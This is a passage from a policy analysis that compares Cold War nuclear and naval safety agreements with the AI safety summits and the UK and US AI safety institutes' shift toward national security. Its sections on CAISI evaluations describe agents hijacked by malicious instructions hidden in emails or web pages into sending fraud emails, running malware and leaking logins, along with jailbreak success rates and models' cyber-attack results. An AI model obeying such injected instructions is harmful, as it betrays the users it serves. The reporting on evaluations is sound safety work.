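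In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Early discussions alongside the main negotiations showed that both sides worried about accidental war, so the delegations set up two working groups, one on nuclear incidents and one on improving the hotline. As Alberque and colleagues recount, the Soviets wanted joint action against attacks by third countries, and limits on submarines and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. The Americans wanted each side to notify the other of accidents, interference with warning systems, and certain missile launches. The final agreement was much closer to the American list.

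The text appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). The main duties are these:

- Each side keeps up its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and improves them as it sees fit.
- Each tells the other immediately about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and tries to make its own weapon harmless.
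- Each tells the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, where this could lead to war.
- Each gives advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

Neither side had to show the other how its safeguards worked. They sent urgent messages over the hotline, and from 1972 they discussed problems privately in a joint commission that also handled the SALT agreements.

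It is hard to tell whether the agreement worked, partly because the emergency it was written for never happened. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning screens show a large Soviet missile attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter after newspapers reported the false alarm. The agreement let each government judge whether an event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and a government embarrassed by a mistake has good reason to decide that the mistake posed no such risk.

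Communication went better in October 1986, when a missile tube exploded aboard the Soviet submarine K-219, which was carrying about 30 nuclear warheads off Bermuda. The submarine later sank. Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the accident and assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The 1971 agreement was meant to encourage this kind of behaviour, but there were more immediate reasons for it. The nuclear power station at Chernobyl had exploded that April, and the Soviet government's secrecy had badly damaged its reputation. "Seems Chernobyl had an effect," Reagan (1986) wrote in *Diary Entry*. The National Security Archive (2016), which published the Soviet leadership's discussion of the accident, adds that both leaders were preparing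 for a summit in Iceland.

Some people at the Soviet meeting feared that the Americans would salvage the wreck and study its design. The head of the navy reassured them that the design was out of date. This is roughly what we would expect from Ding's account, since it is easier to be open about an accident when there is little left to hide.

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

The evidence for the Incidents at Sea agreement is better. During the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, aimed guns and lights at each other, and staged mock attacks. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making low passes near the American aircraft carrier *Essex*, and the bomber's whole crew died. The United States proposed talks that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions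 because they kept the discussion practical and out of the political limelight. The two countries signed the agreement on 25 May 1972.

The rules govern how captains and pilots behave near the other side. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations, and ships on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Neither side may simulate an attack, shine lights at a ship's bridge, or perform aerobatics overhead. The navies usually give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, and they report incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the rules do not affect the size or weaponry of either fleet.

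Naval officers also ran the agreement afterwards, which the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers one reason it succeeded. The two navies met every year to go through complaints. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

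Incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). Pedrozo took the figure from another writer, and it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the rules, because relations were improving at the time for other reasons. The October 1973 war in the Middle East is a better test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, without a serious incident between them.

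The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the following April the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the *Harlan County*, an American ship watching a Soviet exercise. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), American officials considered postponing the 1980 review. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to complain about violations, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim the United States had broken the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

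The reviews continued through bad relations in later decades too, and the two navies were still holding them in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The agreement had limits, though. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The agreement also has no rules for submarines that follow one another underwater, where a collision could be far worse but each navy most wants to keep its movements secret.

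### Safety at nuclear power stations

Cooperation on civil reactors took a different form. Chernobyl showed how secrecy could harm safety within a single country. Tests at another Soviet plant in 1983 had revealed that inserting the control rods to shut down a reactor of this type could briefly increase its power. Chernobyl's operators did not understand this danger when they pressed the shutdown button in 1986.

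In 1989, nuclear power companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow, with members from both sides of the Cold War. Engineers from one company inspect another's plant and report their findings privately to the plant's managers. Members also share reports of faults and near-accidents. An operator can admit a mistake without alerting the press or a regulator, and operators in other countries can check whether they have the same problem.

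The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in 1996. Its members report regularly on their reactors and answer one another's questions, but they face no penalty for a poor report. The convention covers only civil power stations on land, not submarine reactors or plants that make material for bombs. An earlier treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, which countries began to sign a week before the K-219 explosion, is broader but lets each government decide whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon.

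Leaving out the military helped make the civil bodies possible. Russian, American, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani engineers can discuss pumps and valves without having to describe a warhead. The bodies' record is respectable but inconclusive. Japan was a member of both when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. The United States and Russia later opposed a Swiss proposal to strengthen the convention, which shows that keeping weapons off the agenda doesn't guarantee that governments will accept strict rules.

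### How far the precedent carries over to AI

The Cold War agreements disprove the strongest argument for exclusion, that rivals can't cooperate on safety once the subject is military. They are much weaker evidence on whether a general AI safety summit should take up military topics. Nobody negotiated these agreements at a general meeting on nuclear safety, and talks on the hotline progressed only when the superpowers left a large forum for a small one. The precedent therefore supports separate military talks more than a mixed agenda.

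The Cold War precedent also covers only some kinds of cooperation. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes misunderstandings less likely without limiting either side's arms. The 1972 rules at sea were another. Both are poor evidence that rivals would share methods for making AI models safe, which is closer to sharing the design of a nuclear weapon's lock.

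**Safety and capability.** A rule against buzzing aircraft carriers makes neither navy better at fighting, but sharing an AI safety method may strengthen a rival, as Bucknall and colleagues warned. Nuclear safety measures could raise the same problem. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to Europe until he had a plan to lock them, so the locks made it easier to station more weapons near the Soviet Union. American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks even though they had military value as well as improving safety. The problem is more common in AI and harder to assess in advance.

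**Verification.** Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model is software that anyone with the file can copy. Many of the works Hatz reviewed therefore express doubt that governments could verify a treaty limiting AI. Mauricio Baker, in one of these works, is more hopeful because inspectors could count the specialised chips that large models need. The 1971 and 1972 agreements avoided this difficulty because neither required anyone to count weapons. It also helped that both crews could see a dangerous manoeuvre at sea and that radar could pick up an unannounced missile launch. By contrast, a government might never learn that a rival's AI system had failed inside a military network, so it could not tell whether the rival was keeping a promise to report such failures.

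**Commercial technology.** Admirals could change what happened at sea by giving orders to their captains. But companies build the most advanced AI models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of them. Pedrozo raised a similar problem when he argued against an Incidents at Sea agreement with China. Most of the harassment of American ships came from Chinese civilian agencies, fishing boats and cargo vessels, which an agreement between navies would not bind. An AI agreement between defence ministries would have the same weakness unless each government could also get prompt reports from its companies.

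The World Association of Nuclear Operators looks like a better model here, because its members run the plants. But power companies in different countries seldom compete for customers, and an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide, and one may gain from another's failure, so they would have less reason to be frank with each other, at least until an accident threatened the whole industry.

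The precedent also comes from the United States and the Soviet Union rather than the United States and China. According to Alberque and colleagues, China has resisted an agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches, citing operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering. However, it has such an agreement with Russia, and it notified the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024. Alberque and colleagues found that modest, clearly defined notification agreements have lasted, while broader and more intrusive schemes have often failed. For example, a planned American-Russian centre for exchanging launch data failed because of disputes over missile defence and trust.

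## The AI safety summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi: military uses left off the agenda

The hosts of the AI safety summits left out military AI. Governments have met four times in this series and have not set rules for armed forces in any of their main statements. The international bodies for nuclear power station safety could leave out weapons because a reactor and a warhead are different machines, but civilian and military AI are not so clearly separated.

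| Summit | Main statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration: more than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

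### What the hosts put on the agenda

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, set out the scope of the first summit. It defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from an individual to the whole world. Military AI would easily fit that definition. The government then narrowed the subject to two dangers from "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. These were misuse, such as planning a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. On misuse, it wanted countries to work together against "non-state actors". It left some subjects to other international bodies, including misinformation, bias and mass automation, but did not list military use either among these or among the dangers to be discussed.

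Accounts of this omission differ. Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars UK complained in Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons* that the summit had "explicitly ruled out" military applications. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems wrote that the summit "did not cover defence". The committee's wording fits the scope paper better, because the paper does not explicitly rule them out.

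The organisers' idea of safety also steered the discussion away from weapons. A witness who explained the agenda to a UK parliamentary committee reduced safety to who has access to powerful capabilities and whether a system does what its user intends. A weapon that reliably kills the people its commander wants to kill would count as safe by the second criterion.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of possible catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Its list of areas where AI is already in use includes housing, education and justice, but not defence. The signatories included Ukraine and Israel, both then at war.

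The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that military use came up as "one further risk", though it was not the main subject on either day. Britain and other countries responded by welcoming the separate REAIM summit on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had held in February 2023.

At Seoul, leaders added innovation and inclusivity to safety as the summit's aims. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the leaders who backed it, and China's is not among them. The next day, a larger group of ministers, from 27 countries and the EU, signed a statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They promised to agree on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards.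 One of their examples was a model that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The main statement came a little closer to military matters than those from earlier summits. Its long list of subjects for "global reflection" included respect for humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, but the statement did not mention weapons.

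The French armed forces ministry dealt with weapons at a separate event in Paris during the summit. About two dozen governments, most of them European, endorsed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-Enabled Weapon Systems. They held that a weapon operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command should never make life-and-death decisions. Neither the United States nor China joined them. France had in effect run a civilian forum and a military one, and the military forum attracted fewer than half as many signatures as the civilian one.

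India's AI Impact Summit had seven themes, including skills, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI. None of them was military.

The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on frontier AI that the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations. The 2025 and 2026 editions cover only general-purpose AI, which excludes weapons software built for a single task. The 2026 edition is narrower still, covering only emerging risks at the frontier of what AI can do. Both editions cover the danger that general-purpose models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, but neither has a chapter on how armed forces use AI. The report therefore leaves aside uses such as an army planning air strikes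 with a general-purpose model.

### The case for a civilian agenda

Supporters of leaving military uses off the agenda argue that it makes it easier for people to attend and speak openly. Governments can send their science and commerce ministries. At Bletchley Park, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and neither had to answer for a weapons programme. Delegates can discuss most of the evidence without security clearances. University scientists can take a leading part, as they did in the International AI Safety Report led by Yoshua Bengio, because much of the research on general-purpose models is public. They would have far less to review on targeting systems, because armed forces and their suppliers keep the test results private.

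Britain's own papers give some support to this argument. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 emphasised shared interests. Three months later, the Ministry of Defence took a very different tone in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). Its priority was "to maximise our military capability in the face of growing threats". It refused to define autonomous weapons, partly because campaigners would use a definition as the starting point for a ban. It also expected adversaries to use international law to hold back British research while they pursued unsafe systems. The two papers had different purposes and writers, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how quickly one government's attention moved from shared dangers to its rivals when the subject became military.

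The best contemporary evidence that China's presence affected the agenda comes from Michael Frank, then at the Washington think tank CSIS. In its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, he noted that the discussion of cybersecurity at Bletchley Park seemed to cover only non-state actors, but many people in Washington who work on AI and cybersecurity worried mainly about China, including its theft of AI companies' secrets. Frank thought the organisers were unlikely to want an argument between rivals after making a major effort to bring China in. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, and it concerns cyberattacks rather than armed forces in general.

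There is no direct evidence that China would have stayed away from a summit with military AI on the agenda, and the indirect evidence is mixed. China attended the REAIM summit in South Korea in September 2024, which was entirely about military AI. Fox News reported that some 60 countries, including the United States, supported a "blueprint" there and that China did not. This suggests that a military agenda may deter China from signing a forum's documents but not from attending. But China had also declined to sign at the AI summit in Seoul that May, when the agenda was civilian.

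China had other reasons to come to Bletchley Park. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that British and Chinese security interests had aligned on two dangers, misuse by non-state actors and AI systems that "simply go rogue". Both were on the summit's agenda. A week before the summit, several Chinese scientists, including the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao, had also joined foreign colleagues in calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI.

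Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, suspected China of less cooperative motives. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that talking about safety might buy China time to develop its own AI. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American export controls had made parity unattainable, they might also want strict international rules to slow the United States down. On this account, concern about relative gains could give a rival a reason to join a safety forum as well as a reason to stay out.

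A civilian agenda may have mattered more to the people who opposed China's invitation. Cheung's *The Race to Regulate* reported considerable pushback in Britain and from the United States, the EU and Japan. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, publicly criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recalled that Britain had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network, and that in 2022 the heads of the British and American security services had appeared together to warn about China's growing technical capabilities.

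Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Huw Roberts made the practical case in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, for which RUSI, a London defence think tank, asked six experts what they expected. He argued that safeguards to stop Western models from helping someone make a biological weapon would achieve little if Chinese models gave the same help. That argument works for a shared danger from terrorists, but inviting Chinese officials to discuss British weapons would have been much harder to defend. Excluding military uses therefore probably helped get the two rivals into one room, but more by making the invitation acceptable to Britain and its allies than by meeting any known Chinese demand.

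### The uses most likely to kill

Critics object that the summits left out AI systems already helping to kill people. Bree Megivern, writing for Defense Priorities after Seoul, called military AI "the elephant in the room". Her example was Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The Israeli military has denied that the system selects targets and describes it as a database for human analysts. Schaake pointed to Ukraine, where forces use facial recognition and other commercial AI tools with few rules. A mistake by such a tool could lead a drone operator to kill the wrong person.

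Megivern also argued that AI safety efforts as a whole will be ineffective unless leaders regulate military uses. That goes too far, because a test that stops a chatbot from helping a terrorist is worth having whatever happens in Gaza. But her narrower complaint is hard to rebut, because the British organisers' scope paper allowed for narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, if it had dangerous capabilities, and a targeting system could qualify.

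The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives a more technical version of the objection. Engineers can't establish that a system is safe without specifying what people will use it for, in what conditions, and how much failure is tolerable. By this standard, testing a general-purpose model for civilian use reveals little about whether it is fit for war. AI Now adds that commercial and military systems overlap too much for standard controls to work on one without affecting the other. It thinks the lack of evidence strongly supports a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide adequate assurance. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security also considered it nearly impossible to separate civilian from military uses, but he emphasized a different consequence, that whoever leads commercially will probably lead militarily. If he is right, a summit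 on civilian frontier models already deals with a source of military power.

Two contributors to RUSI's survey wanted the summit to take a different approach. The philosopher John Tasioulas saw an urgent need for treaties restricting military AI and other uses that could kill on a massive scale. He also wanted pragmatic engagement with China, so he evidently thought organisers could pursue both. Major Patrick Hinton of the British Army wanted defence to share what it had learned. Armed forces already manage lethal equipment, and Britain has a Defence Safety Authority that regulates and investigates them. He thought civilian developers were still working through questions of accountability that soldiers had long faced.

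An exchange in the House of Lords shows why sharing such lessons would be difficult. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) reproduces the debate on the weapons committee's report. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a committee member, recalled newspaper stories about an American AI system that had "killed" its operator in a simulation. The committee asked the United States about it and was told that it had never happened. An American air force officer had told the story and then explained that it was only a thought experiment. Hamilton accepted that the denial might be true but regretted the lost chance to learn, since airlines make flying safer by telling one another about failures. If a close ally can't find out whether a military accident took place, a summit that includes China will not find out easily either. Military accidents are therefore a poor subject for open exchange, though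 this also means that nobody outside is checking them.

The organisers reply that other forums exist for weapons. In its answer to the Lords committee, the British government called a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons the most appropriate place to advance negotiations. It also cited REAIM and its own work with NATO. It said the Bletchley principles were "well aligned" with its ethical principles for defence and promised to look at ways to apply them more explicitly.

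How convincing this is depends on whether the other forums make progress. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with Caution* (2023), the Lords committee found that a year of discussion in the UN group had produced "no substantive results" and was surprised that Britain wanted to confine the subject to it. The government pointed out that the group had since received a stronger mandate to draft elements of an agreement. That was procedural progress, but in the meantime it gave no protection to the people Schaake and Megivern were worried about.

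### Rivalry came in anyway

National rivalry had entered the Bletchley Park summit by its second day, even though military uses were off the agenda. Sunak chaired a smaller meeting that day of AI companies and governments that Britain called "like-minded". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they agreed to test new models before and after release against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". China did not back the agreement. Wu attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, but Britain left him out of its list of participants and the group photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had already said that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions.

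The ten countries and the EU in the testing agreement are exactly the ones that signed the next leaders' statement, the Seoul Declaration, six months later. China had been part of the broad discussion of shared dangers, but not of the inner group of American allies and partners that formed around testing. This may explain China's absence from the Seoul Declaration better than anything on the agenda there.

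Wu also brought up the rivalry in his opening speech at Bletchley Park, where he defended the free release of AI models and insisted that every nation had the right to develop and use AI. Drexel took the second point as a reference to American chip export controls, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier. The two sides could have this argument without mentioning weapons. Robert Trager, who helped write the proposal for international governance of civilian AI, was less troubled by such tension. He told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons even when their relations were poor.

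In a reversal of their earlier positions, China signed the main statement at Paris and the United States refused, as did Britain (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes that used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Britain, which had hosted a summit without defence on the agenda fifteen months earlier, objected partly because the statement did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security, according to a spokesperson. It probably had threats such as cyberattacks in mind rather than the conduct of its own forces, but a purely civilian text had still given at least one government a reason not to sign.

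Kraus links the American position partly to competition with China, including the alarm when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. But the Trump administration also disliked foreign regulation of American companies and associated "AI safety" with left-wing politics. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose AI in 2023, well before Trump's election, after the French company Mistral began building such models. Investors and companies had also seen how much money AI could make. A military agenda caused none of this, and a ban on military topics could not have prevented it.

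Keeping weapons off the agenda therefore spared the summits one kind of dispute, but not disputes over trade, regulation and technological leadership. Including weapons would not obviously have worked better. Few governments signed the Paris declaration on weapons, which suggests that the same language in the main statement might have driven some away. But the United States did not sign the main statement even without that language.

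Excluding military uses became a more serious omission as armed forces grew more willing to take risks with AI. Kraus describes a 2025 NATO plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need. Its drafters wanted to "win the technology adoption race" and accepted that speed brought some procurement risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe classed this kind of competitive pressure as structural risk. Because the summits dealt only with civilian AI, participants had no occasion to question it.

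By New Delhi, the summits' agenda had widened to much of what AI does in society but still left out military uses, and the hosts could no longer explain the omission by a need for focus. Britain had planned for about 100 people and a short list of dangers. India's summit was so large that Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who had served on the UN's AI advisory body, complained of too little real debate. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) describes a session there in which speakers discussed groundwater for data centres, languages that leading models don't cover, and the shortage of women speakers.

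The United States did sign in New Delhi, along with China. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, nevertheless told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States had supported the first International AI Safety Report but declined that month to back the second, which China supported. Both reports were civilian in scope.

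## The AI safety institutes and their turn to national security

Around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models, which a summit lasting a day or two could not do. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and told them to put more weight on national security. The institutes offer the closest thing in this dispute to a before-and-after comparison, because the same organisations continued under a different framing. The comparison is rough, especially in the United States, where a new president had taken office a few months before the change.

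### The original mandates

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid progress in AI. The institute would examine four things:

- whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or obtain weapons
- harm to society, including bias, psychological harm and damage to democracy
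- how well safeguards worked
- whether people might lose control of advanced systems

Security was part of the institute's remit from the beginning. The government wrote that both "safety and security are in scope", and that some tests required such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them. But it also promised to make the institute's work "available to the world".

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In a May 2024 plan, the department based the institute on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The department also wanted the rules for AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", a group that plainly did not include China.

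In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member and had no official counterpart to the institutes at the time, although several Chinese organisations formed one the following February.

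For the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its command of several languages, and whether it made up facts when answering questions about a text. They mainly wanted to know why different testers get different results from the same model, and Chinese engineers could have taken part in the test without learning any secrets.

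As the network prepared to meet, the American institute announced a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security. Its members included the Department of Defense (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They would test models for dangers in nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, and conventional military capabilities. One stated aim was to stop adversaries from misusing American innovation. The institute therefore took up military capabilities and the threat from adversaries while Joe Biden was president and "safety" was still in its name.

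### What the new mandates changed

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced a new name for the country's AI safety institute, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

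Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. That was fair as regards weapons and cyberattacks, but bias had also been among the institute's original priorities. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025), Kyle explained the new name using only examples of misuse. On the same day, however, he told Parliament that dangers might also come "from the models themselves" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). He added that Britain would share the institute's research "with our allies", though the institute has continued to publish much of its research publicly.

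The American change was sharper. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the American institute a new mandate and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also asked the centre to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems", look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and follow international competition. Finally, it told the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

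| Subject | Britain, 2023 | Britain, from February 2025 | United States, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Kept | Kept |
| Bias | Included | Dropped | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept | Not listed |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a listed priority | Added | Not listed |
| Back doors and influence in adversaries' AI | Not a listed priority | Not listed | Added |
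| International competition in AI | Not a listed priority | Not listed | Added |

In Britain, "national security" mostly meant protection from criminals, terrorists and hostile users, a goal rival governments may share. In the United States, it included the performance of rival countries' AI industries. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, so he was not simply replacing safety with security. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw the change as a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness, which fits the American mandate well.

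### The DeepSeek evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and on 30 September 2025 CAISI released an evaluation of DeepSeek's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The testers used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, including public ones and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

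The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In the cost comparison, an American model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that cheaper model as GPT-5-mini.

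The testers also examined whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents from a user's task. Attackers can hide such instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details.

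A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

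CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". He concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

None of this makes the measurements wrong. The hijacking result matters to anyone who uses these models, including a company in Shanghai whose AI agent reads its email. But in its announcement, CAISI warned developers, consumers and the American government about the weaknesses without advising DeepSeek on how to fix them. It also included prices and market share, which have little to do with safety. A Chinese engineer could reasonably have read the announcement as an advertisement for American products and missed the useful part.

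The evaluation also brought back a kind of bias testing. Britain had dropped bias from its institute's work and the new American mandate did not list it, but CAISI now measured political slant in model answers under the heading of foreign influence. It therefore treated a Chinese model's slant toward the Communist Party as a security problem, though its mandate did not require it to look for slants of American origin.

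### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI's later assessments were drier in tone. In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Those figures can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek scores because CAISI had enlarged the set of questions.

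In May 2026 the centre published an evaluation of another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). It combined the results of many tests in a statistical model borrowed from school examinations. Each AI model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the AI model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI converted the results to a points scale on which every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

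CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. On benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its own benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look worse. It also reported a result that favoured DeepSeek: V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Lutnick did not boast this time. Still, "eight months behind" is a measure of relative position, and officials can learn little from it about how much harm either country's models could do.

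The assessments published in July 2026 were more useful for safety. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, but its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards anyway. This also makes DeepSeek's 94% less alarming, because a determined criminal would not have needed the jailbreak.

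The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control, meaning they could run any code on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

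In another test, models had to break through a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

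China shares the danger these results describe, since criminals could use Kimi K3 against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones. A network that included China could have published much the same findings.

### The argument that security language lowers the bar

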